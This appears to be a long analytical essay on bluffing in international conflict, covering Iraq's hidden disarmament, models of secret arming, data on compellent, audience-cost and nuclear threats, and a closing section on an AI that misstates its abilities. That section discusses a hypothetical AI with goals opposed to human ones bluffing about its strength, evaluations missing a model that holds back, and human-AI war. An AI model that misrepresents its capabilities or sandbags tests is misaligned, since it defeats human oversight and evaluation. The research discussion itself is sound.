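In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, saying that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Iraq had secretly destroyed its weapons twelve years earlier. Its rivals had overestimated its strength, the opposite of the mistake American commanders made in 1950 when they failed to see a Chinese army. Rivals had also overestimated Germany and the Soviet Union, but in Iraq's case the mistake contributed to an attack.

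### Secret destruction

Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, and against its own people. By the time it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it also had a biological program, and a nuclear program that might have produced a bomb within a few years. An American-led coalition drove it out of Kuwait early in 1991. That April, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up all these weapons and let inspectors verify that it had. Economic sanctions would stay in place until then, but the Council did not have to lift them once Iraq disarmed, and several of its members had just fought Iraq.

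Iraqi scientists wanted to admit everything at once because they didn't think they could hide programs with thousands of employees. Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, overruled them. According to a lecture by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023), who has worked with Iraqi records and officials' private papers, Kamel decided that Iraq should declare only what he thought foreigners already knew.

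The plan began to fail almost immediately. Inspectors under David Kay photographed trucks carrying away equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons program. Iraq denied having one, then admitted it within days. In September inspectors seized documents about the program, which led to a four-day armed standoff in a parking lot, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

Iraq also had thousands of chemical weapons, and some biological ones, that it had not declared. Officials later said they had feared an attack if they admitted this. In the summer of 1991 Iraqis burned the weapons, blew them up or dumped the chemicals in the ground, without telling the UN. War on the Rocks points out that they did not keep the records needed to prove it. Saddam seems to have thought this counted as disarming. He told his advisers in August 1991, "I have given them everything," and complained that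 he had received nothing in return.

### From the chicken farm to the invasion

In 1992 UN inspectors privately told the US and British governments that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was mostly accounting. The CIA had already judged in October 1991 that Iraq was almost certainly obstructing inspectors more to keep its options open than from fear of revealing past offenses. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this judgment was sensible at the time but that nobody seriously reconsidered it afterwards.

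Early in 1995 the inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence of its biological program. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it. Kamel replied that Iraq had hidden its biological weapons in its declarations about chemical ones, so an admission would reopen every file. In July Iraq compromised by admitting to making large quantities of biological agents but denying ever putting them into weapons.

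In August Kamel fell out with other members of the ruling family and fled to Jordan, where he talked to inspectors and American intelligence officers. His former colleagues didn't know how much he would reveal, so they packed documents from the weapons programs into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on his farm, and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. The CIA later accepted this as "a genuine attempt to come clean", in a review quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of the attempts to disarm Iraq. But at the time, the boxes and Kamel's interviews made the inspectors trust Iraq less, because they revealed programs that the inspectors had not suspected.

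American policy also gave Iraq less and less reason to cooperate. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes.

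Under threat of invasion, Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002. They found missiles that exceeded the UN's 150-kilometer range limit by about 30 kilometers, but no stockpiles of banned weapons. The invasion began the following March. Kay led the search that followed. By October 2003, according to the Acronym Institute, he had found remnants of programs, including a secret network of laboratories, but no weapons. He later told Congress, "We were all wrong." His successor, Charles Duelfer, published a final report in September 2004.

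### Was Saddam bluffing Iran?

The best-known explanation for Iraq's behavior, drawn mainly from the Duelfer Report, is that Saddam wanted Iran to suspect that he still had the weapons. In the report's key findings, *Regime Strategic Intent*, Duelfer's team judged that Saddam's main goal was to end the sanctions and that he wanted to rebuild his weapons afterwards, chiefly because of Iran. The team added that he needed to appear militarily strong to deter enemies at home and abroad. *About Those Iraqi WMD* describes this view as meaning that he had to look armed to Iran while persuading the United States that he had disarmed.

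Deterring one rival while reassuring another is hard when both see the same evidence. Suppose the harm to the regime would be 0.5 from an Iranian attack and 1 from an American invasion. If doubt about its weapons makes an Iranian attack 10 percentage points less likely, the regime gains 0.05. That gain disappears if the same doubt makes an American invasion 5 points more likely. Keeping up the doubt might therefore have been worthwhile in the mid-1990s, when the United States relied on sanctions and occasional air strikes, but by late 2002 it was far too risky. Saddam ordered cooperation that winter to avoid giving President George W. Bush "any excuses to start a war".

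(Iran later had a similar problem with a real capability. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that during the regional war of 2023–2025 Iran tried to gain leverage from its ability to make weapons-grade uranium, but that its nuclear program ended up making it less secure.)

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers a different explanation. Iraq could not get the sanctions lifted by denying its past programs, but each new admission exposed an earlier lie and made relief less likely. The regime also had trouble controlling its own officials. Ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to believe that the order to cooperate was genuine. Some people hid centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. Some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he said Iraq had no weapons.

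If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq in 2002 was concealing what it had done in the past, not bluffing about its strength, but its rivals assumed it was concealing weapons.

### What the records show

Much of the evidence for the Iran explanation comes from prisoners. Saddam told George Piro, his FBI interrogator, that he had feared an Iranian invasion. An Iraqi general told American researchers that Saddam had practiced "deterrence by doubt". Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, reports that the general later withdrew the claim, saying Western media reports had influenced him. Duelfer's team warned that many detainees avoided incriminating themselves because they expected to face trial. Fear of Iran was also a more respectable motive to give an American interrogator than fear of punishment for testing biological weapons on political prisoners,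 which Iraqi officials had discussed among themselves.

But Helfont writes that scholars have found no trace of deterrence by doubt in millions of pages of records from before the invasion. In 1998 Saddam told his colleagues that Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw". Iraq had also publicly denied having any for years, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to frighten Iran.

Records from early 2002 show that Iraqi officials considered printing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. If keeping Iran in doubt had been the main policy, we would expect someone to have objected that publication would end the doubt. Instead, the officials mostly worried about breaking nonproliferation treaties and exposing former suppliers. Some also wanted to protect details of Iraq's missiles, but Braut-Hegghammer found that military security was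 not a central theme.

The timing of Iraq's admissions also fits her account. Iraq usually admitted what it thought the inspectors already knew, and it admitted the most after Kamel defected. A government trying to impress Iran would have had no reason to disclose so much just because a defector might talk.

Helfont describes another motive for secrecy, which the political scientist Gregory Koblentz has studied. Saddam had entrusted the Special Security Organization, which protected him from coups, with hiding weapons in 1991. Fully disclosing the deception would have exposed that agency to inspectors at a time when American intelligence had penetrated the inspections and Washington wanted Saddam out of power.

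None of this entirely rules out the Iran explanation. Saddam could have valued Iran's uncertainty about his weapons without saying so, and UN inspectors suspected this motive as early as 1992. But some of those inspectors took part in the investigation after the invasion, so its similar conclusion does not independently confirm their suspicion. Iran probably explains why Saddam wanted such weapons and hoped to have them again, but Braut-Hegghammer's account better explains why he failed to convince anyone that they were gone.

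### Why absence is hard to prove

Inspectors can prove that a country has weapons by finding one, but to prove that it has none, they would have to rule out every place it could have hidden them. When they find nothing, they therefore have to rely on how likely their search was to find weapons if there were any.

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Iraq has a hidden stockpile, and that a search would have a 90 percent chance of finding it if it exists. If the search finds nothing, the inspector should lower the estimate to about 9 percent. But an inspector who has caught Iraq moving equipment out of the back door may think a search would have only a 20 percent chance of finding a stockpile. Finding nothing then lowers the estimate only to 44 percent. Past deception may also raise the initial estimate. If the inspector starts at 90 percent, the estimate is still 47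 percent after the more reliable search finds nothing.

The inspectors therefore also tried to account for everything Iraq had ever made, by comparing production with use and confirmed destruction. Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991 made this accounting impossible to complete. If Iraq had made 10,000 shells and could prove what had happened to 95 percent of them, 500 would still be missing, and inspectors could not tell whether those had been destroyed or hidden. Saddam complained in 1998 that Iraq had met 95 percent of the UN's demands and that the last 5 percent might take another ten years.

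By the time Iraq was telling the truth about its weapons, its efforts to avoid suspicion looked like more deception. In late 2002 its officials received orders never to mention "nerve gas". Iraq had none, and didn't want anyone who overheard the words to think it did. Officials also left out of their new declarations some facts they had given in earlier ones, fearing that Washington might interpret them as violations. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council about intercepted messages in which Iraqis ordered a site cleaned before an inspection. Iraqi records later showed that they had been worried about residue from a program that had ended long before.

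The Iraqi nuclear scientist Jafar said that attempts to limit the damage to Iraq's credibility had "triggered the opposite effect" because each cover-up led to another (quoted in Milan 2020, *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*). For years, Iraq lacked what Anne Sartori calls a reputation for honesty, partly because each attempt to restore it revealed evidence of older lies.

### Attacking on suspicion

Debs and Monteiro explain the Iraq War with their model of secret arming, in which a rival may attack a state that has built nothing. David Lake, a political scientist who disagrees with them about the war, wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that their key innovation is a delay between investing in weapons and becoming stronger. During the delay, a rival can still attack to stop the program.

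In a simplified version, A holds 0.2 of a prize and B holds 0.8. A can spend 0.1 on a secret program that will raise its share to 0.5 unless B attacks first. If B attacks, any program ends and each side loses 0.1. B must decide whether to attack without knowing if A is arming.

| | B does not attack | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | A gets 0.2, B gets 0.8 | A gets 0.1, B gets 0.7 |
| A arms in secret | A gets 0.4, B gets 0.5 | A gets 0, B gets 0.7 |

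If B never attacked, A would arm. But if A always armed, B would attack, and A would then do better not to arm. So, as in the game with one demand, neither side always makes the same choice. A arms one time in three, which makes attacking and waiting equally good for B. B attacks two times in three, which makes arming and not arming equally good for A. In 900 such disputes, B would attack 600 times, and A would not be arming in 400 of those.

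A state that is not arming fares worse when war is easier for the attacker. If B lost only 0.05 by attacking, A would arm one time in six, but B would still attack two times in three. Five-sixths of those attacks would fall on a state that was not arming. The threat of an easy war deters A more often, but B can't see when the threat has worked.

Inspections can prevent these attacks even if they miss some secret programs. If they caught more than half in time, A would expect less than 0.2 from arming even if B never attacked without evidence. A would then not arm, and B would have no reason to attack. A guest post on Duck of Minerva adds that inspectors make arming more expensive by closing off the cheapest sites. In this example, A would have no reason to arm if the cost of a program rose from 0.1 to 0.3.

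The model fits Iraq only in part. In the model, B knows exactly how often states like A arm, and it attacks some innocent ones because it can't tell them from armed ones. American officials were much more confident than B that Iraq was armed, and they were wrong. By 2003 they also had inspectors in Iraq who were finding no stockpiles. Duelfer later called Iraq's decision to let the inspectors in a "key indicator" that it didn't have large stocks, according to PBS (2004).

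### Would disclosure have prevented the war?

By the end of 2002, Iraq may have had no way to avoid an invasion. In March 2002 Bush told a group of senators that "we're taking him out". In July his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, told the diplomat Richard Haass that the president had already made up his mind on Iraq. In March 2003 Bush said privately that American troops would go in even if Saddam left the country. *Sanctions with Inspectors* concludes from this that Saddam could have done nothing to prevent the invasion. Iraqi officials thought so too. One described the war as "a done deal" to the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, in February 2003.

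Other remarks by Bush suggest he was less certain. In February 2002 he wondered aloud whether Saddam might change if he thought the United States would overthrow him. Blix thought Iraq's proposals for settling the remaining questions could have worked within months, perhaps weeks. But American commanders did not want to keep their troops ready through the summer heat, so the inspectors had less time than they needed.

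Whether proof that the weapons were gone would have prevented the war depends partly on why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* (Stieb, 2023) divides scholars into two schools. The security school thinks the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, while the hegemony school thinks it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American power. If the hegemony school is right, such proof would have removed the main public argument for the war but not the administration's reason for it.

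Belief in the weapons was not enough to cause the war. Governments across Europe and the Middle East, including some that opposed the invasion, suspected that Iraq had them, and the United States had suspected it for years without invading. Disclosure in the last few months before the invasion would probably not have prevented it, especially as Iraq had no weapons left to hand over.

If Iraq had destroyed its weapons in front of inspectors in 1991, it would have had far fewer lies to protect and much better evidence in 2002 that it had disarmed. The sanctions might have stayed anyway, since the United States increasingly wanted Saddam gone. After his capture, Saddam told his interrogators that destroying the weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. When they asked whether Iraq should also have disclosed everything at the start, he called that a very good question but did not answer.

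## Does bluffing pay? The statistical and experimental evidence

A few famous cases can't show how often bluffing succeeds. Political scientists have compiled data on hundreds of threats and disputes, and some have tested threats in laboratory games. Very little of this work measures bluffing directly, mainly because a successful bluff looks just like a sincere threat that succeeds.

In the game with one demand, B couldn't tell bluffers from strong opponents, so B conceded to a fifth of each group (25 of the 125 bluffers and 100 of the 500 strong ones). An outsider would see the other 100 bluffers make a demand and then back down, but couldn't pick out the 25 successful bluffs among the 125 concessions, and so might conclude that bluffs always fail.

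Historians can sometimes identify a successful bluff from government records, but for most disputes nobody has done that work. The records may not settle the question if the leader had not decided whether to fight, as may have been true of Hitler in March 1936.

### How rivals' choices distort the record

Rivals also choose which disputes to enter, so the crises researchers can study are not a fair sample of all the occasions when a threat might have mattered. In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon (2002) used this to explain a puzzling disagreement. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had studied 58 crises in which one state threatened to defend another against attack, and counted 34 successes. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases and accepted only ten, with two successes at most. They rejected most of the others because they saw too little evidence that the attacker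 or the defender was serious. The success rate fell from almost 60 percent to at most 20 percent, although removing doubtful threats might have been expected to raise it.

Suppose, for example, that 100 states are considering challenging a defender. Eighty are opportunists, which challenge only if they expect no resistance and give up if threatened. The other 20 will challenge it regardless and ignore all threats. If the defender has a reputation for fighting, only those 20 challenge it, and every threat it makes in response fails. If it has a reputation for avoiding fights, all 100 challenge it. When it threatens them, the 80 opportunists, who expected no resistance, give up, so 80 percent of its threats work.

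The defender with the tougher reputation avoided 80 challenges altogether. A list of crises would leave those out, so someone who studied only the crises would wrongly conclude that threats work best for states that nobody expects to fight.

Fearon compares two German decisions to show the same effect. In 1903 Germany was using gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts, and German diplomats thought the United States was very unlikely to interfere. President Theodore Roosevelt gathered a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although Roosevelt probably would not have gone to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor apparently thought Russia was about as likely to fight as not. Russia's mobilization was a much more believable threat than Roosevelt's fleet, but it didn't stop Germany, which had accepted the risk of war with Russia before the crisis began.

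Doubtful threats can therefore succeed often in a set of crises, even though doubt doesn't help them, because they tend to be made against opponents who were hoping for an easy gain. A bluffer also has its best chance against these opponents.

### Threats that demanded a change

The most useful data on this question come from Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011). It covers 210 compellent threats, in which a state explicitly demanded that another change the existing situation and threatened force if it refused. The target complied fully in 87 cases, or 41.4 percent.

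| Threats | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| With a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Without a show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| All other nuclear balances | 177 | 45.8% |
| Democratic challenger | 65 | 40.0% |
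| Other challenger | 145 | 42.1% |

These comparisons each cover one difference without controlling for anything else, and Sechser warns that they are no substitute for a fuller analysis.

The overall success rate also doesn't show how well bluffs worked. Sechser kept threats that may have been insincere because leaders at the time often couldn't tell which ones were. He did not record which threats were bluffs. If 42 of the 210 threats were bluffs, for example, the 87 successes could include all of them or none. Sincere threats would have succeeded 27 percent of the time in the first case and 52 percent in the second.

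Sechser excludes any case in which a state took what it wanted before making a demand, such as the march into the Rhineland. He also leaves out Zhou Enlai's warning of October 1950, because American troops had not yet entered North Korea and Zhou was asking the United States to leave the situation as it was.

The data do include the Soviet Union's empty threat to France over Suez, which Sechser counts as a success. But the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, wanted to continue the operation. He stopped because he couldn't go on without Britain, which had given in mostly to American pressure. So even when we can identify a bluff in the data, the target may have backed down mostly for other reasons.

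The most striking difference in the table is between threats with and without a show of force, such as a mobilization or conspicuous maneuvers. This fits the theory that costly signals are more convincing than words. But governments that mean their threats are probably also more likely to mobilize, so their sincerity may explain part of the difference.

The figures do set a limit on one kind of bluff. Only six threats without a show of force won full compliance in more than 80 years, so at most six bluffs of that kind can have done so. (This leaves out partial successes, and vague threats that contained no clear demand.)

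The spending figures don't show that a state does better by looking weak. Strong states often get their way without making an explicit threat, so the targets they do threaten are likely to be unusually stubborn. Strong states may also demand more. Sechser has argued that targets have an extra reason to resist a powerful challenger, because more is at stake for their reputations.

### Do leaders pay for backing down?

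James Fearon's theory of audience costs depends on domestic audiences punishing leaders who threaten and then back down, but researchers disagree about whether this happens.

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for evidence that the public punishes leaders for empty threats, using crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states. They concentrated on four cases that seemed most favorable to this theory: Suez, the Cuban missile crisis, the 1962 war between China and India, and the Iran hostage crisis. They used polls, newspapers and parliamentary debates to see whether the public punished the leader and, if so, for what. They found hardly any punishment for the empty threat itself.

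At Suez, Britain and France gave Egypt 12 hours to pull back from the canal and let their troops in. They threatened to use whatever force was necessary, but gave up within days. In a poll in early November 1956, 44 percent of British respondents thought military action was wrong and 37 percent thought it was right. After the ceasefire, 53 percent approved of how Anthony Eden had handled the situation. Eden resigned in January because of his health, and his party won a larger majority at the next election.

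Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. President Jimmy Carter threatened military action the following April, failed to free the hostages, and lost the election that year. But by January, three months before the threat, 58 percent of Americans thought he should have taken stronger action. Snyder and Borghard conclude that voters punished him for a weak policy, and would have done so without the threat.

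They also argue that leaders rarely make the kind of threat the theory requires. Governments usually keep their threats vague, which leaves them a way out. In an earlier study of twentieth-century crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that committed a leader to something he was not already committed to. They also found that pure bluffs were extremely rare, and vague when they occurred.

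Survey experiments give the theory more support. Michael Tomz asked people about imaginary crises and found that they disapproved of leaders who made a threat and didn't carry it out, even after he accounted for their views on policy. Many said such a leader was inconsistent or incompetent. Snyder and Borghard object that a survey draws attention to the broken threat, which news coverage may not do. In similar surveys, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that people disapproved much less when the president could cite new information as a reason for backing down.

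Another test of the theory is whether democracies make more effective threats, since voters can remove their leaders. Several statistical studies had found that they do. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, reexamined the two datasets behind most of this work and called the evidence "surprisingly weak". In a passage quoted by Washington Monthly's *Are Threats More Credible When They Come From Democracies?* (2012), they report that most of the apparent democratic victories were not successful threats. The datasets list military incidents and crises of every kind, many of which involved no relevant threat. In Sechser's own data, democracies' threats succeed about as often as those of other states.

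### Estimating penalties that nobody sees

When researchers look for leaders who were punished for backing down, the largest penalties may be the hardest to observe, because leaders who expect severe punishment will try to avoid having to back down.

Some researchers try to get around this with structural estimation. They model a dispute as a game, leave the size of the penalty for backing down unknown, and search for the value that makes governments' actual choices most likely. If a country rarely backs down first, even when doing so would otherwise suit it, the estimated penalty is large. The estimate is reliable only if the game reasonably describes what governments do.

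In *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (2015), Kurizaki and Whang applied this method to disputes between 1919 and 1939. They estimated that leaders of every type of government face audience costs, and that democratic leaders face larger ones. The penalty for backing down can be so large that a leader would prefer war to concessions. They also found that a target is more likely to give in when the challenger faces a larger penalty.

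Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, studied 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007. In their game, each country chooses every month between peace, a threat or similar crisis move, and an attack, and both take the future into account. They then calculated what would happen if one country's penalty for backing down rose, considering each pair from both sides:

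- In 78 percent of cases, the country would back down less often.
- In 75 percent, its opponent would back down more often.
- In 81 percent, the country would start more disputes, because it could expect to do better in them.
- In 65 percent, peace would become more likely in the long run, largely because opponents would start fewer disputes.

These percentages count how often an effect goes in a given direction, and an effect could be very small and still count.

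The third result contradicts Kurizaki and Whang, who found that larger penalties make countries more cautious about starting disputes. The two studies cover different periods and use different games. In Kurizaki and Whang's game, a crisis happens once and only the state that started it can be penalized for backing down. In Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's game, disputes can recur and either side can be penalized. Kurizaki and Whang also assume that the penalty varies linearly with a country's democracy score. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated each country's penalty separately and found that it correlated only weakly with democracy (about 0.18). South Korea, Israel and India had moderate penalties compared with other democracies, perhaps because voters who live with a dangerous rival give their leaders more freedom.

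If larger penalties do encourage countries to start disputes, this could help explain why democratic threats don't succeed more often. Democracies may use their extra credibility to take on harder cases.

The structural estimates seem to conflict with Snyder and Borghard's cases because the two approaches measure different things. Snyder and Borghard looked for punishment of leaders who broke their word. In Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's game, the penalty is whatever a country loses by backing down before its opponent, whether or not it made a threat. This could include wounded national pride or the anger of voters who wanted to fight. Snyder and Borghard agree that the public cares about national honor.

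If the public punishes any retreat, a leader who was going to retreat anyway loses little more support at home by bluffing first. The public would discourage the bluff only if it also punished leaders for failing to carry out a threat, and the evidence that it does comes mostly from surveys.

### The effect on later disputes

Other governments may respond more strongly than voters do when a state backs down. In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) used data on 2,332 military incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001 to examine whether states that back down face more challenges later. They counted a state as having a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and assumed that the effect faded steadily over ten years.

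Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a state that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in the previous ten years. They controlled for how often the state had been involved in disputes, since active states have more chances both to yield and to attract challenges. The result also held when they compared each pair of countries with itself over time, which makes it less likely that lasting differences between countries explain it. But a state may yield because it has recently become weaker in ways the data don't show, and that weakness could also attract challenges.

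The increase was smaller, about 60 percent, among countries that had not taken part in the earlier dispute. It was much larger when the new challenge concerned the same issue. A state that had just given way over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face another territorial challenge, while yielding over other matters had no statistically clear effect on territorial challenges. The state's reputation persisted after a change of leader. Winning a fight seemed to deter challenges, since states without a recent military victory were 50 percent more likely to face one than states that had won the year before.

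Critics of the idea of reputation had reached a different conclusion from historical documents. Daryl Press studied Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American officials in the Cold War, and found no evidence that they predicted an opponent's behavior from its past retreats. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that leaders use past behavior to judge what a rival cares about before a crisis starts, and during the crisis they mostly discuss new information. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister thought Britain would not fight, because it had given way over Suez and Rhodesia. (Britain did fight, so a reputation can affect a rival's decision and still mislead it.)

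The study measures the effect of yielding, not bluffing. Under its measure, a state that concedes quietly gets the same bad reputation as one that threatens and then retreats. The results therefore can't be used to test the prediction, from Anne Sartori's theory of reputations for honesty, that bluffing adds to the damage.

### Costless threats in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researcher decides who is strong and can see every bluff. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, had students play a game in which a defender faced eight possible challengers in turn. A third of the defenders were strong, meaning they earned more by fighting than by giving way, and the rest were weak. Challengers didn't know which kind they faced but could see how the defender had responded to earlier challenges.

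The students first played the game five times without communicating. Then defenders could send each challenger a message saying whether they would fight. Nobody else saw the message, so defenders who broke their word lost neither money nor reputation. In theory, every defender should threaten to fight and every challenger should ignore the threat.

Threats deterred many of the first challengers in the sequence. Without messages, 83 percent of them entered, compared with 38 percent of those who received a threat. For the second challenger, threats reduced entry from 100 percent to 52 percent if nobody had tested the defender yet. From the third challenger on, threats no longer deterred entry against defenders who had not backed down, probably because challengers could rely on what the defender had done. But even after a defender had backed down and shown that it was weak, threats reduced entry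 slightly, from 95 percent to 85 percent.

Weak defenders were also more likely to fight the first challenger when they had threatened to. Some threats that would have been bluffs were therefore carried out, although the defender gained nothing by keeping its word. Tingley and Walter suggest that some people may dislike being inconsistent. Alternatively, a threat may have shown the challenger that the defender understood the game.

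Everyone in the experiment played without messages first, so some of the fall in entry may have come from experience. The estimate of how much defenders changed their behavior comes from only 16 people, and students playing for small sums may not behave like heads of government. Tingley and Walter note that several earlier experiments in which players had opposing interests found that costless messages had little or no lasting effect.

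The result still suggests that an empty threat can work against a rival that knows almost nothing about the state making it. Governments rarely know so little about each other. Tingley and Walter summarize Sartori's study of disputes between 1816 and 1993 as finding that diplomatic messages could change an opponent's mind only if the sender had already made them credible by using force at some cost.

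### Nuclear threats

Nuclear threats should be a good test of bluffing, because carrying one out could be disastrous for the state that made it. In *Standoffs*, a study of more than 200 compellent threats, Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that threats from states with nuclear weapons succeeded no more often than threats from other states. Other researchers, including Matthew Kroenig, found that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal tends to win crises. Few of the cases on either side included a threat to use nuclear weapons, so both mostly measured the effect of having them.

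Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, looked only at cases in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use nuclear weapons. An earlier version, *Compelling with the Bomb?* (2024), counted ten such threats since 1945, of which three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat in the Cuban missile crisis, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. With only ten cases, reclassifying one would change the success rate by ten percentage points.

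Downes and Glaser argue that selection makes most of these outcomes hard to predict. A state that knows its rival might make a nuclear threat takes the rival's weapons into account before entering a crisis, so the states that stay in are fairly evenly matched in strength and determination. The result then depends on what they learn about each other during the crisis. But if the threat comes as a surprise, the size of the arsenals should matter more. Japan did not know about the atomic bomb when it went to war, so it could not have taken the bomb into account.

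The Soviet threat that succeeded in 1969 may have been a bluff. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border that March, and in September a Soviet writer with KGB connections wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet nuclear weapons were aimed at Chinese nuclear sites. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, cites Michael Gerson's study of the crisis, which found no evidence that Moscow ever seriously considered a nuclear strike. Gerson thinks the threats were meant to push China into negotiations. If he is right, one of the three successes on Downes and Glaser's list came from a threat that the Soviet Union probably did not intend to carry out.

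Researchers can't calculate a success rate until they agree on what counts as a threat, which is especially hard with recent Russian statements. The American broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, and December 2024. Perkovich thinks only one deserved to be taken seriously. He classifies most of the others as allusions, which remind people that Russia has nuclear weapons, or as gestures, such as a widely filmed exercise of nuclear forces.

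Perkovich judges a statement by asking whether it came from the leader who can order a launch and contained a clear demand, whether the state's losses met its own stated conditions for nuclear use, and whether the state needed to act at once. For military moves, he considers secrecy a warning sign. A state preparing a real attack has reason to hide its moves, while a state trying to frighten its rival wants them to be seen. This makes costly signals harder to interpret, because the most visible moves may be the least dangerous.

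The exception came in September and October 2022, when Russian forces were retreating in Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would use all available weapons to defend its territory, and added, "This is not a bluff." American intelligence, which had intercepted Russian military communications, told President Joe Biden that there was up to a 50 percent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if its lines collapsed and it was in danger of losing Crimea. Those conditions were not met, so we can't tell whether Putin would have carried out the threat.

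Perkovich warns against both exaggerating such threats and dismissing them. Governments that treat every allusion as a threat may give up too much at first and then stop paying attention, while those that assume every threat is a bluff may miss a real one.

### Resolve and capability

Most of this evidence concerns resolve, and it suggests that a bluff about resolve can work, especially against a rival that knows little about the bluffer and is hoping for an easy gain. But words alone have rarely won full compliance with a major demand, and a state that backs down can expect more challenges afterwards, particularly over similar issues. Nobody has been able to work out from these gains and losses how much bluffing helps or hurts a state on average. A government deciding whether to bluff would also care less about that average than about how much its rival knows.

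There is almost no statistical evidence on exaggerated capability. To study it, a researcher would need to know what each state had, what it claimed or displayed, and what its rival believed. Sechser's spending figures cover only the first, so they can't show whether a state gained by looking stronger than it was.

The other two are hard to collect even for a single well-documented case. Attributing every American overestimate of Soviet missiles to Khrushchev's claims, for example, would credit him with mistakes he did not cause.

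Many exaggerations are also missing from the data because they come without an explicit demand. When Hitler told British ministers in 1935 that his air force had reached parity with theirs, he wasn't threatening to attack if they refused him something. Cases of hidden strength can be missing for a similar reason, since a state that hides its strength may make no threat at all.

The closest experimental evidence comes from bargaining games in which players can lie about what they would receive if the talks failed, which is similar to exaggerating how well one would do in a war. Tingley and Walter describe an experiment by Rachel Croson and colleagues in which such lies improved players' results in the short term, but other players later punished them for lying. The lies came to light soon enough in the laboratory for other players to respond, but between states the truth may take years to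 emerge. Historians also probably know more about the exaggerations that failed than about those that nobody discovered.

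## What the cases suggest about an AI that misstates its abilities

Khrushchev could exaggerate his missile force until American satellites photographed the launch sites. Goldstein thinks an AI's strength would be much harder to check. His argument, published in *AI & Society* in January 2026, covers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can plan around other agents' choices, and have roughly human-level power. He expects such systems and humans to disagree unusually often about who would win a war, so he suspects bluffing could have a larger effect between humans and AIs than between states.

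### Why AI strength is hard to judge

Goldstein gives seven reasons, and the most important is that tests of AI don't measure fighting strength. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice exam into a chance of winning a war. Goldstein also cites papers that found systematic flaws in the design of AI tests. A low score may therefore come from a poor test rather than a model holding back.

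British officials in the 1930s estimated the number of German aircraft fairly well, but they were badly wrong about what those aircraft would do. A count still limits the error, as it did when satellites ended the belief in a missile gap. No comparable count would settle what an AI can do.

Goldstein's account of AI progress weakens this reason a little. He cites research on scaling laws, which finds that the average error of language models falls predictably as developers use more data and computing power. But he also cites models that could suddenly do tasks that smaller models had failed. A developer might therefore predict the next model's average performance well and still miss an ability that would matter in a conflict.

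Another reason is that AI systems often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence from simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the opposing leaders. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of its eight games with one. Someone who had watched only the games without a deadline would probably have thought it too passive to be dangerous. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

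Goldstein also points out that because developers train AI systems instead of writing the systems' plans by hand, they have little insight into how a system will pursue its goals. This is true, but it doesn't clearly make an AI harder to judge than a foreign government. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and repeat a test many times, and no one can do either with a foreign leader.

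The other four reasons concern the war itself. Humans and AI have never fought one, so there is no record to learn from. They might fight over data and control of the internet instead of territory. Weapons that kill people may not harm computers. And AI systems would make decisions much faster than people.

The British bombing forecasts support the first two of these, since they show how badly planners can misjudge a new kind of war. The other two are weaker, because a difference that both sides know about, such as the fact that a biological weapon won't infect a data center, need not make them disagree. Today's language models also need seconds or longer to work out a plan, not the nanoseconds Goldstein describes.

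### From uncertainty to disagreement

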